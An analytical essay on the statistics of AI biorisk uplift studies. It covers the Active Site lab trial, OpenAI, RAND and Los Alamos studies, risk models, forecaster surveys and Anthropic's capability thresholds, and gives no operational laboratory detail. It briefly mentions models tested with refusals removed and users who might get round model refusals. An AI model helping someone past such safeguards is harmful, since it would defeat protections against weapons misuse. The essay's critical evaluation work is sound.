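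The Active Site trial showed no rise in its primary endpoint, but the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. The table lists how many people succeeded at each task, out of 76 in the internet-only group and 77 in the AI group, with the risk ratios and one-sided p-values reported by Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Internet-only group | AI group | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
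| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing human cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

A lead on four tasks out of five is not surprising in itself. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still lead on at least four of the five 19% of the time with independent tasks, and 33% of the time with the correlation of 0.5 from the model above.

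The tasks in the trial were far from independent. In its summary, Active Site says that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each one. If so, the success rates in the table would predict that 1.5 people in the AI group and 0.9 in the internet-only group would finish all three, or between two and three people in all, but nine did. Some of the difference arises because participants had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce the virus. But even if everyone who produced the virus had also succeeded at growing cells, the prediction would be only about four. The successes clustered in the same capable people, so having a few more or fewer of them in one group would affect several rows of the table at once.

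The evidence of uplift is strongest for growing cells, but whether the result is significant depends on the test. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.059 for everyone the researchers randomised, while the preregistered test, the bell-curve approximation for two proportions, gives about 0.04. Hong and colleagues switched to Fisher's test before they learned who was in which group, because so few people were succeeding at some tasks that the approximation was unreliable. That was a sound decision for the trial as a whole, though the approximation would have been adequate for this task, where 95 of 153 people succeeded. With a two-sided test, the p-value would be above 0.05 by either method. The choice of test should not change anyone's view of whether chatbots help novices to grow cells.

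The study did not correct for multiple comparisons among the four secondary tasks, on the grounds that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill. OpenAI had made the opposite choice. The reasoning is fair if each result supports a claim about its own skill, but the more results a reader looks at, the more likely one is to stand out by luck. The paper's tables of task success, intermediate milestones and speed contain 31 p-values that compare the two groups. If AI made no difference, one or two of them would probably be below 0.05. Four are below that threshold, and three of those concern growing cells.

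Those three are partly the same finding, because a group in which more people succeed will usually also look faster. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02) and in a median of three attempts instead of four. The fourth low p-value is for how quickly people passed the warm-up task. One test of the timing gives 0.016, while a comparison of the average time to success over the whole study gives 0.36.

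### Leaving out the people who stopped attending

The result for growing cells is significant (p = 0.025) in Hong and colleagues' per-protocol analysis, which includes only the 128 people, 64 in each group, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or had already completed all five tasks. In that analysis, 51 people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 in the internet-only group.

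When the researchers left out 25 people, the p-value more than halved, but the risk ratio rose just from 1.25 to 1.28. Only four of the 25 had succeeded, two of the 13 in the AI group and two of the 12 in the internet-only group. Without the 25, the success rates rose to 80% and 63%, so nearly the same ratio gave a gap of 17 percentage points instead of 14. Outcomes within each group also became more uniform, which made the gap easier to distinguish from chance.

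Dropping non-attenders from the analysis can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on the first day, but access to a chatbot may affect who keeps attending, so the people who remain may not be comparable.

Suppose a study has 100 people in each group, half of them able and half struggling. Able people succeed 80% of the time and struggling people 20%, with or without AI, so half of each group would succeed if everyone stayed. But 20 struggling people leave the AI group because the chatbot confuses them, and 20 able people leave the internet-only group because they are bored. Among those who remain, 46 of 80 succeed in the AI group (57.5%) and 34 of 80 in the internet-only group (42.5%). The risk ratio is 1.35, although AI had no effect on anyone's success and the same number of people left each group.

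The Active Site trial shows little sign of a bias that strong, since the people who were excluded did about equally badly in both groups. A committee blinded to group assignment decided who counted as having completed the study. But nobody can check whether the leavers in the two groups were alike in ability, and anyone who finished all five tasks was included, so inclusion depended partly on the outcome being measured. The figures for everyone randomised, 1.25 and p = 0.059, are the better summary, and the per-protocol result adds very little to them.

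### Counting steps

The most striking trend in the trial is that the AI group was ahead at nearly every step. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22. Active Site's own post gives the count as 16 of 17. It doesn't list the 17 steps, but they are probably those of the three core tasks, which have five, seven and five steps in the paper. The RNA task has the other five. In both counts, the one exception is the final step of assembling DNA.

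Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If a few more people in the AI group pass the first step by luck, the AI group will probably still be ahead several steps later, even if AI contributes nothing. The 22 steps therefore can't be treated as independent coin tosses, which would come up heads 21 or more times only about once in 180,000 tries.

Suppose 75%, 50% and 25% of participants reach the first, second and third steps of a task, and AI makes no difference. With large groups, the AI group has a 1 in 4 chance of leading at all three steps, compared with 1 in 8 if the steps were independent. For four such tasks, the chance of leading at all 12 steps would be 1 in 4,096 if every step were independent. Allowing for the dependence within each task raises it to 1 in 256, and overlap between the tasks would raise it further.

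Many of the steps also require little skill. Four are completed when a participant reports starting a task, and three more when a participant requests materials, whether or not they are the right ones. For the DNA task, the AI group made its first request sooner than the internet-only group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

The count also depends on which steps are included. The 22 steps leave out the preregistered milestone for producing the virus. Ten people in each group reached it, which is a very slightly lower rate in the AI group because that group was larger. The researchers instead used a lower threshold on the same measurement. They may have had a good reason, since 14 people in the AI group went on to produce enough virus, so some evidently did so without reaching the milestone. But keeping the milestone would have added a second exception.

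A separate analysis in the paper avoids most of these problems. Hong and colleagues counted each participant once per task, by the furthest step they reached, and estimated how much AI improved the odds of getting further. The probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is a respectable trend, but much weaker evidence than a figure of 1 in 180,000 suggests. The statistical model assumes that AI improves the odds by the same factor at every step. This assumption fits the DNA assembly task badly, because the AI group was ahead until the last step and then fell behind.

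### When one result is significant and another is not

A significant result and a non-significant one don't by themselves show that two studies conflict, or that AI helps in one case and not in the other, though readers often draw these conclusions. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern showed why in 2006 with two hypothetical studies that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is clearly significant and the second is far from significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two studies are quite compatible.

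At the end of the Active Site trial, most participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning. In the internet-only group, people with higher scores were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020). In the AI group, the link was not significant (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). But the two odds ratios are almost identical, and when Hong and colleagues tested the difference between them directly, it was not significant (p = 0.90). The results therefore don't support the claim that AI makes up for differences in reasoning ability.

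The same caution applies to the experts and students in OpenAI's study. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard error of each cohort's gain in accuracy was 0.45 points. The experts' gain of 0.88 would then be significant without a correction, and the students' gain of 0.25 would not. The difference between the gains would be 0.63, with a standard error of 0.64, which is too uncertain to show that GPT-4 helps experts more. Also, only the experts had the version of GPT-4 without refusals. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two cohorts.

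Researchers sometimes describe similar evidence differently depending on the question. Within the AI group, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), but they conclude that heavier users "did not perform better". They describe a similar pooled trend, also positive with a wide interval, as suggesting a modest uplift. The trend among heavier users should be described the same way, with the added warning that the study did not randomly assign people to use the models heavily.

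### Pooling, and analyses chosen after the results

When several weak results point in the same direction, it makes sense to combine them, as Hong and colleagues did for the five Active Site tasks. Pooling uses far more data than the primary endpoint and offers another way to handle multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction leaves each task's estimate unchanged but requires stronger evidence for significance. The researchers' model instead pulls each task's estimate towards the average, which makes estimates that are extreme by luck less extreme.

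Under the model, there is an 85% probability that AI helps with a typical task, or odds of roughly six to one. A benefit is therefore fairly likely, but its size, estimated at 1.42-fold, is uncertain.

The size of the estimate also depends on what the analyst averages. Adding up the successes gives 150 out of 385 in the AI group and 129 out of 380 in the internet-only group, a ratio of 1.15. The average of the five ratios in the table is 1.25. The model's 1.4 is higher than both, probably because it is an average over the possible ratios for an imagined new task. That task may be a hard one, where few people succeed without AI and the ratio can be larger, and the largest possible ratios pull up the average. None of the three numbers is wrong, but a reader who sees only "1.4-fold" cannot know that adding up the successes gives about a third as much uplift.

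A more general objection to analyses chosen after seeing the data is that researchers can pick, without intending to mislead, the outcome, group of people or model that makes a pattern appear. Hong and colleagues openly label their pooled model post hoc, but they built it only after the primary endpoint proved uninformative, and they might not have built it if that endpoint had shown a clear uplift. If researchers run extra analyses mainly when the planned one finds nothing, null results get more chances to turn positive than positive results get to turn null.

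In misuse research this lopsidedness may be tolerable, because missing a real uplift could be the worse mistake. It is still a reason to give a post-hoc estimate less weight than an identical planned one. The post-hoc estimate is most useful for designing the next trial, with the pooled measure as the primary endpoint and enough participants to detect a 1.4-fold rise.

### Counting studies by their verdicts

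Counting the studies that did and did not find significant uplift, as readers often do, is an unreliable way to summarize the research, even when all the studies are sound.

In the invented study from the first section, 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 15 of 100 with it, giving a p-value of 0.29. Suppose five teams run this study and all get exactly this result. A tally would show five null results and no positive ones, but the combined data show a significant difference, with 50 successes in 500 without AI and 75 in 500 with it (p = 0.017).

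Tallying significant results becomes more misleading as studies accumulate. If AI raises success from 10% to 15%, a study of that size has about 19% power, so only about 19 in 100 such studies will find a significant effect. Someone who tallies all 100 will be more confident that AI does nothing than someone who tallies five. Altman and Bland describe the same problem in trials of clot-dissolving drugs.

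People began counting uplift studies by their verdicts almost as soon as there were two. OpenAI's study appeared just after RAND published a null result on planning biological attacks, and a forum post entitled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* described the two studies as similar in design and results. OpenAI, however, wrote that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and suggested reasons why RAND had concluded otherwise, including RAND's smaller sample and its use of teams. The post did note that OpenAI's study could not detect small effects, and a later edit added Marcus's objection, but the title still reads "no effect".

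Counting studies' conclusions gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the smallest published laboratory study, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

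On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five with only the internet (one-sided p = 0.26). After a second attempt, the totals were four and three (p = 0.50), or three and two if only samples in which the final test detected the protein count as successes (p = 0.50). With one success in the internet-only group, the difference would have been significant only if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. An expert also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the results after two attempts partly reflect the expert's advice.

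The Los Alamos researchers write that their results are consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift. They also argue that significance tests make no sense for such studies, because people differ too much and outcomes are too hard to measure, and that researchers should describe in detail how participants use the AI. Detailed observation is a good reason to run a pilot, and it is how they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants and still estimate the effect. The researchers published what happened to each participant on each day, so others can include the study in a combined analysis.

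Four of the five studies in this section, by OpenAI, RAND, Los Alamos and Active Site, found no significant uplift. In the fifth, by Zhang and colleagues, novices answered biology questions on a computer about four times as accurately with AI as without. This four-to-one count is not strong evidence against uplift, because the OpenAI, RAND and Los Alamos studies were small, none of the four could rule out a moderate effect, and the fifth measured something different.

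A meta-analysis weights each study's estimate by its precision, usually one divided by the square of its standard error. The result of combining the two laboratory trials this way depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst chooses beforehand. Pooling Los Alamos's first-attempt result with Active Site's primary endpoint gives a risk ratio of 1.20, with an interval of 0.42 to 3.45. Pooling it with Active Site's result for growing cells gives 1.26, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.62. The ten-person Los Alamos pilot carries about 31% of the weight in the first calculation and less than 2% in the second, because only nine people in the larger trial reached the primary endpoint. An analyst who saw both results could choose the one that suited their argument. Both calculations are rough, and neither gives a reliable estimate, because the counts are very small and the tasks differ.

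The analyst would therefore have to decide in advance which studies to include and which outcome to take from each. Each participant should count once, however many steps or tasks they attempted, unless the statistical model accounts for repeated results from the same person. The effects also need a common scale, because OpenAI scored answers out of ten while the laboratory trials recorded success or failure. Converting between the two requires knowing how much individual scores varied. This is possible for OpenAI's study because its data can be downloaded. It may not be possible for trials that companies describe only in a summary, and leaving those out would bias the result if companies are more willing to publish full numbers when the uplift is small.

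The hardest problem is that the studies differ in ways that probably change the effect. OpenAI tested a 2023 model with experts and students on written tasks, and Active Site tested several mid-2025 models with novices at the bench. An average of their results would not describe any actual model or group of users. A meta-analysis can estimate how much the true effect varies between studies, but it needs more than two or three comparable trials to do so with any accuracy. The quickest way to get those trials would be for several teams to agree in advance to run the same task with the same primary endpoint and pool the results.

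## When a small uplift matters

An uplift can be small as a ratio, in percentage points or in its consequences, and people who call a result "small" often don't specify which they mean. Ratios and percentage points can rank results differently. In the Active Site trial, the AI group led by 14 points for growing human cells and only 4 for measuring RNA, but the ratio was higher for RNA.

The size of an uplift doesn't show how serious its consequences would be. They also depend on things an uplift study doesn't measure, such as how many people would try to misuse the skill, what else would stop them, and how much harm one success would do. One extra success in ten thousand attempts may matter a great deal if a successful attack could kill millions. Even a ten-fold uplift would cause no extra harm if nobody ever attempted an attack.

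### Gains over several steps

Suppose a project has three steps, and half of all novices succeed at each one, independently of the others. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, finish the project. If AI raises the success rate at every step from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold increase, then 34.3% finish, 2.7 times as many. The table shows how this gain changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Ratio | Gain in points |
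|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with all three steps | 12.5% | 34.3% | 2.7 | 21.8 |
| AI helps with only two of them | 12.5% | 24.5% | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| AI helps with two, and only 5% manage the third | 1.25% | 2.45% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| AI helps with all three, but able people do well at every step | 26.0% | 47.4% | 1.8 | 21.4 |
| AI helps with all three, and the same people succeed at each | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 20 |

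Adding a hard step that AI doesn't help with shrinks the gain from 12 percentage points to about 1, but the ratio stays at 2.0 however hard the step is. That AI "only helps with the easy parts" is therefore a good argument that the gain in percentage points is small, but a weaker argument that the ratio is small.

Correlation between the steps does the opposite. In the fourth row, half of the people are able and succeed at each step 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 20% of the time. AI raises these rates to 95% and 45%, so the average at each step still goes from 50% to 70%. But many of the able people would have finished without AI, so the ratio falls to 1.8, though the gain in percentage points hardly changes. If exactly the same people succeed at every step, the gains don't compound.

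Retries also reduce the compounding. If people can try each of the three steps three times, with a 50% chance per attempt, 67% of them finish without AI. If AI raises the chance per attempt to 70%, 92% finish, which is only 1.4 times as many. AI then mostly saves time, which could still matter to someone who has limited materials or fears discovery.

The Active Site trial allowed unlimited attempts, and its successes were strongly clustered, so it was poorly suited to detecting compounding across tasks. The risk ratios for the three core tasks multiply to about 1.6, but the observed ratio for finishing all three was 0.79. With nine successes, the data are compatible with either figure.

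In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses the same arithmetic to reassure readers. If each of seven steps works half the time, the chance of finishing is less than 1%, and Olvera concludes that the odds remain extremely low even if a chatbot helps with some of the steps. That is correct for any one person. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at three of the steps, the chance of finishing rises from 0.8% to 2.1%. But that is still a 2.7-fold increase, and whether it matters depends on how many people try.

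### The argument from large numbers

People who find a small uplift alarming usually reason as follows:

1. A very large number of people can use a capable chatbot, and a few of them would like to cause mass harm.
2. Most of those few fail, or never start, because they lack the skill.
3. AI supplies some of the missing skill, so slightly more of them could succeed.
4. One success could start an epidemic that kills a very large number of people.
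5. The expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) therefore rises by a lot, even though any single attempt will probably fail.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, Luca Righetti puts numbers on each premise. Righetti later co-authored the Active Site trial. He considers attacks by individuals or very small groups, and a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 in 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan.

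He starts with 20 million such graduates. He estimates that about 1% could make the virus without AI and 11% could with it, which raises the number from 200,000 to 2.2 million. About 0.03 in a million would try in a given year, and he assumes that AI doubles this rate. One attempt in five leads to an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths. He does similar calculations for 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 200 million others, and allows for attackers whom the authorities stop. He estimates that AI raises the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work, and their median estimates of the annual chance were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

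A rise from 1% to 11% is ten points, but it is also eleven-fold, so this scenario isn't really one of small uplift. Suppose instead that AI lifts the graduates in his model from 1% to 2% and changes nothing else. Ignoring people the authorities stop, the expected number of attempts by capable people rises by about a third, which would mean roughly 700 extra expected deaths a year. No laboratory trial of a practical size could detect a one-point gain.

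One objection is that the absolute chance of success is too low to worry about. Premise 5 allows for a low chance, but the argument fails if the chance is low enough. If the annual risk were one in a million and AI doubled it, the expected toll would rise by two or three deaths a year, and few people would reorganise an industry to prevent that. So the dispute is largely about the baseline risk, which an uplift study cannot measure.

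Other barriers count against premise 3. Olvera points out that equipment in a secret laboratory still breaks down, that its owner can't safely call a technician, and that biological materials spoil. Ho and Berg report a similar objection from virologists, that the necessary facilities are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They also report the reply that quite a lot of people already have access to such facilities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard reagent kits have lowered the material barriers. It also cites a small Anthropic pilot on hands-on skill, in which all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude.

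As the table shows, a barrier that AI doesn't help people overcome reduces the gain in points without changing the ratio. This assumes the barrier stops everyone equally, which may be false. People with access to a laboratory usually have some training already, so the novices whom AI helps most may be the ones without access. The ratio would then shrink too, which is the best reason to doubt that uplift measured in a fully stocked laboratory carries over to the outside world.

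The remaining objection is that hardly anyone tries. Righetti's figures for intent are tiny and rest on judgement because there have been so few cases. If they are ten times too high, the risks with and without AI both fall ten-fold and the relative uplift stays the same. Two people can therefore agree on what a trial found but disagree about whether it matters. The uncertainty is large in any case, with Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk with AI running from 0.15% to 13%.

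### What forecasters made of the null result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the results of the Active Site trial and then to estimate the risk of an outbreak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish the three core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group finished them.

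Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. But the virologists' medians imply a 1.3-fold uplift and the superforecasters' a two-fold one, so the virologists were closer to the trial's result on how much AI would help. The groups are small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

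The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

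If forecasters had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split as uneven as 26 to 9 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the downward shift is probably real. But the trial may not explain all of it, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and some with unusually high estimates may have lowered them for that reason.

Parry and colleagues then asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of the internet-only group and 25% of the AI group succeeded, a five-fold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%.

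A null result reduced the median risk by a third, while a hypothetical five-fold uplift more than doubled it. This asymmetry is reasonable because the outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, and a trial of novices can remove only the part of the risk that comes from novices. The medians give a rough idea of the size of that part. They were 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3% at novice success rates of 5%, 25% and 50%, which is close to a straight line that would reach about 0.2% if no novice succeeded. This suggests that about two-thirds of the 0.3% risk came from sources other than novices.

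The hypothetical answers deserve less weight than the real revisions. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025. The panel that forecast the Active Site trial began its work after that, yet it still gave 0.3%. The two panels had different members, but people probably change their minds less than they say they would.

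Most of these forecasters had expected AI to more than double novices' success, but when the trial found no increase, they either kept their estimate or lowered it slightly. They treated this single null result as modest evidence about one route to an outbreak, which is about as much weight as the trial's wide confidence interval justifies.

### How much uplift counts as meaningful

Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. The most specific public numbers come from Anthropic's system cards, where the company reports its tests of each new model.

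For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the AI group would be a sign that the model had reached its "ASL-3" capability level, at which a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make such weapons. A score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The company then added that an uplift of at least five-fold in a "real-world" trial would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of at most 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable. The measured uplift was about 2.1-fold.

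The company derived the ratios from what it calls "further threat analysis", in which it tries to estimate success rates over the whole route to a weapon, with and without an AI model. It says it uses a probabilistic model to translate trial results into real-world uplift. It has not published the probabilistic model in its system cards, so outsiders can't check why the limits are 2.8 and 5 rather than, say, 2 and 4.

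Anthropic knew that a written plan is a weak stand-in for an attack, and described using similar limits for written trials as conservative. Whether it is depends on how much AI helps with the steps that a written trial leaves out. If it doesn't help with them, the ratio for the whole route is no higher than the ratio for the plan. If it also helps a little in the laboratory, the gains multiply, and a model that stays under the limit in a written trial could exceed it overall. For example, a 1.4-fold gain at each of five independent steps multiplies to 5.4-fold, above the five-fold limit.

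The trials also measured marks, and a 2.5-fold rise in marks is not a 2.5-fold rise in the chance of success. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, participants scored an average of 63% with that model, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% with only the internet. The averages with the two models were 2.53 and 1.70 times the internet-only average. But every participant made at least one critical error, so possibly none of the plans would have worked.

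The ratio also depends on the marking scheme. Under an updated scheme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53 rather than 2.1. The ratio is also imprecise because each group had only eight to ten people. If the "±13%" that Anthropic gives for the scores is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4 runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 limit. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the higher risk level.

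Righetti works in the other direction, from harm to threshold. His threshold is a randomised trial which finds that 10 more in every 100 science graduates can make an influenza-like virus, together with attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. He chose it as a concrete sign that two barriers had fallen, then calculated that this would lead to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. He values these at about $100 billion, which matches the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. His inputs are uncertain, but they are public, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see the result.

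The Active Site trial is easier to compare with Righetti's threshold than with Anthropic's. Its data exclude a gain of 10 points, and its tasks were simpler than making influenza. This is decent evidence that mid-2025 models had not crossed the laboratory half of the threshold for people like the participants, given eight weeks. The trial provides no evidence about the planning half.

Some newer assessments describe uplift with categories or words. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, describes two levels that Anthropic now uses, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The post proposes warning levels between them, based on how much AI reduces particular bottlenecks. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says, with uncertainty, that the model gives "limited" uplift to people who otherwise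 couldn't develop such weapons. The word "limited" avoids false precision, but it is unclear what trial result would contradict it.

### Experts and novices

All of these numbers describe novices or graduates, and some people who work on biosecurity think these are the wrong groups to watch. They argue that experts will benefit from a more capable model well before novices do, because a trained biologist knows what to ask a chatbot and notices when it is wrong. By the time a trial shows that novices can finish the work, people with partial training may have used the same models for years to get past the one step that had stopped them.

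People who worry more about AI helping trained scientists than novices also argue that a null result among novices is not reassuring, because novices are the least likely to pose the danger. They point to past cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a researcher at a US Army laboratory.

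The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly points out that the average American mass shooter has no special expertise, so the risk depends heavily on whether the tools help unskilled people or trained ones. Experts also have less to gain, since many can already do the work or can ask a colleague.

Righetti's estimates show how both sides can be right. In his model, people with doctorates in laboratory biology are less than 0.1% of the population considered, but they are much more capable, and he assumes that they are at least ten times as likely to try. Before AI makes a difference, they account for about half of the expected attempts by capable people, again excluding those whom the authorities stop. In his AI scenario, the share of them who could make the virus doubles from 20% to 40%, while the share of science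 graduates who could make it rises eleven-fold, and people with doctorates then account for about a tenth of the expected attempts by capable people. If AI is a good teacher, these estimates give more reason to worry about novices.

The null result among novices suggests that AI could not yet teach that well in mid-2025, so its effect on experts matters more. If AI had doubled the share of capable people among those with doctorates and done nothing for anyone else, expected attempts by capable people would have risen by about half, but the Active Site trial would have had the same result.

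There is little evidence about uplift for experts. OpenAI's GPT-4 study included them but doesn't allow a fair comparison with students, and the laboratory trials at Los Alamos and Active Site recruited only novices. But according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model could let a well-resourced team replace the very specialised knowledge that a novel weapon requires.

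A trial with experts would be harder to run because one biologist may have three years of experience and another twenty, and such differences can hide the effect of the AI. Researchers could avoid this by having each expert do two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and comparing the two results. People with a biology degree and a little laboratory experience would be a sensible group to start with, since they far outnumber people with doctorates and are much closer to being able to do the work than the novices studied so far.

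## Why a study found little uplift, and how the reason changes what it shows

Two uplift studies can report the same null result for different reasons. In one, the chatbot gives people wrong instructions. In the other, it gives them good instructions, but the internet-only group finds the same ones on the web. A better model will probably change the first result but not the second. Someone who knows only that the difference was not significant can't tell which happened.

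Unlike a small sample, which can hide a real effect, the causes below keep the effect itself small no matter how many people take part.

### What can keep an uplift small

The simplest cause is that the model gives bad advice. A novice who follows a wrong instruction may do worse than one who never received it. If this is why a study found little uplift, the result holds only for models that make the same mistakes. It is also weak evidence about trained people, who are more likely to notice an error and ignore it.

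A study may find little uplift because participants don't get the good answers the model could give. For example, someone who asks why an experiment failed without saying what they did will receive a list of general possibilities. In that case, the study measures what these participants got out of the model in the time they had. Practice would improve their results, and so would a model that asked for the missing details. An attacker with months to learn might get much more from the same model.

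A model may also refuse to answer, in which case the study measures its safeguards as well as its knowledge. That is useful to a company that wants to know whether its product is dangerous as sold, but it doesn't show how much the same model would help with its safeguards removed. A more capable model that refused just as reliably would produce the same null result.

A study can find little uplift because its task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it, with or without AI help, or so easy that almost everybody does. Slightly more experienced participants might show a large uplift on the hard task, because they are close enough to finishing for advice to make the difference.

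Lastly, the internet may already contain everything the participants need. This cause should last longest as models improve, because a better model might save people time but can't add much to information they can find themselves. Little uplift for this reason is reassuring about the chatbot but not about the risk, because the internet-only group may have done well.

| Why the uplift was small | What a better model would probably change | What a more skilled user would probably change |
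|---|---|---|
| The model gave bad advice | Uplift appears | Some uplift, if the user can spot errors |
| Users did not get good answers out of it | Some uplift, if the model copes with vague questions | Uplift appears |
| The model refused | Nothing, while it keeps refusing | Uplift, if the user gets round the refusals |
| The task was too hard | Little, unless the model helps with the hardest step | Uplift may appear |
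| The task was too easy | Nothing | Nothing |
| The internet already sufficed | Little, apart from time saved | Little |

Several of these causes can affect the same study. To tell them apart, researchers need, in addition to the final success counts, the conversations between participants and models, a record of refusals, and the model's score on the same task without a person.

### RAND's teams

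The 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest is a good example of a null result with too many possible causes. The researchers asked small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models, which RAND did not name. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale for how workable they were. Neither model made a statistically significant difference to the scores.

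The RAND researchers noted that the models' answers largely mirrored information already on the internet. If that is the whole explanation, the result should last, because the same information will still be online when better models arrive. But the researchers also described attack planning as beyond what models of the time could help with, and a stronger model could overturn a result that depends on that limitation.

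Refusals may also explain the result. The teams used models with their safeguards in place and had trouble getting useful answers, so the scores can't show whether the models had little to offer or the safeguards blocked it. The distinction hardly matters for someone with an ordinary account in 2023, but it is very important for estimating how much the same models could help someone who had got past the safeguards. OpenAI avoided part of this problem in its study by giving its experts a version of GPT-4 that answered directly.

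Late in the study, RAND added another team with more relevant experience, and it produced the highest-scoring plan. The researchers remarked that scores seemed to vary more with a team's make-up than with access to AI. A single team that wasn't randomly assigned is weak evidence about the effect of experience, but it is a stronger reason for caution about the study's main comparison. Each team produces one plan, so the sample size is the number of teams, not the number of people. If capable teams score far above weak ones, chance differences in which teams received which tools can outweigh the effect of the tools.

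Suppose researchers compare four teams that have AI with four that don't. By a rough calculation, they have an 80% chance of a significant result (on a two-sided test at the 5% level) only if AI raises scores by about 2.4 standard deviations, which would put the average AI-assisted team ahead of about 99% of teams without AI. So the study could miss a substantial uplift even if the models had answered every question well.

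RAND's result therefore supports only the conclusion that the models of 2023, with their safeguards on, did not transform the plans of teams like these. It doesn't help us choose between the explanations, so it gives no firm basis for predicting what a later model would do.

### What people did with the models in the Active Site trial

The cause is easier to diagnose in the Active Site trial because the researchers kept detailed records. They can largely rule out refusals, since the models ran without the filters that block dangerous answers. Leakage is also an unlikely cause. In exit surveys, only four of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported using AI tools for help, each in at most a quarter of the sessions, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

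People in the AI group did use the models. Hong and colleagues counted an average of 23 prompts a day, and the group searched the internet less than the other group did. But the amount of text each participant exchanged with the models over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text). Although the models could interpret photographs, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

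The trial's results don't support some readers' claim that the missing photographs prove the participants didn't know how to use AI. The explanation is plausible, since a novice could photograph a dish of cells and ask whether they looked healthy. But people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), the task where a photograph ought to help most.

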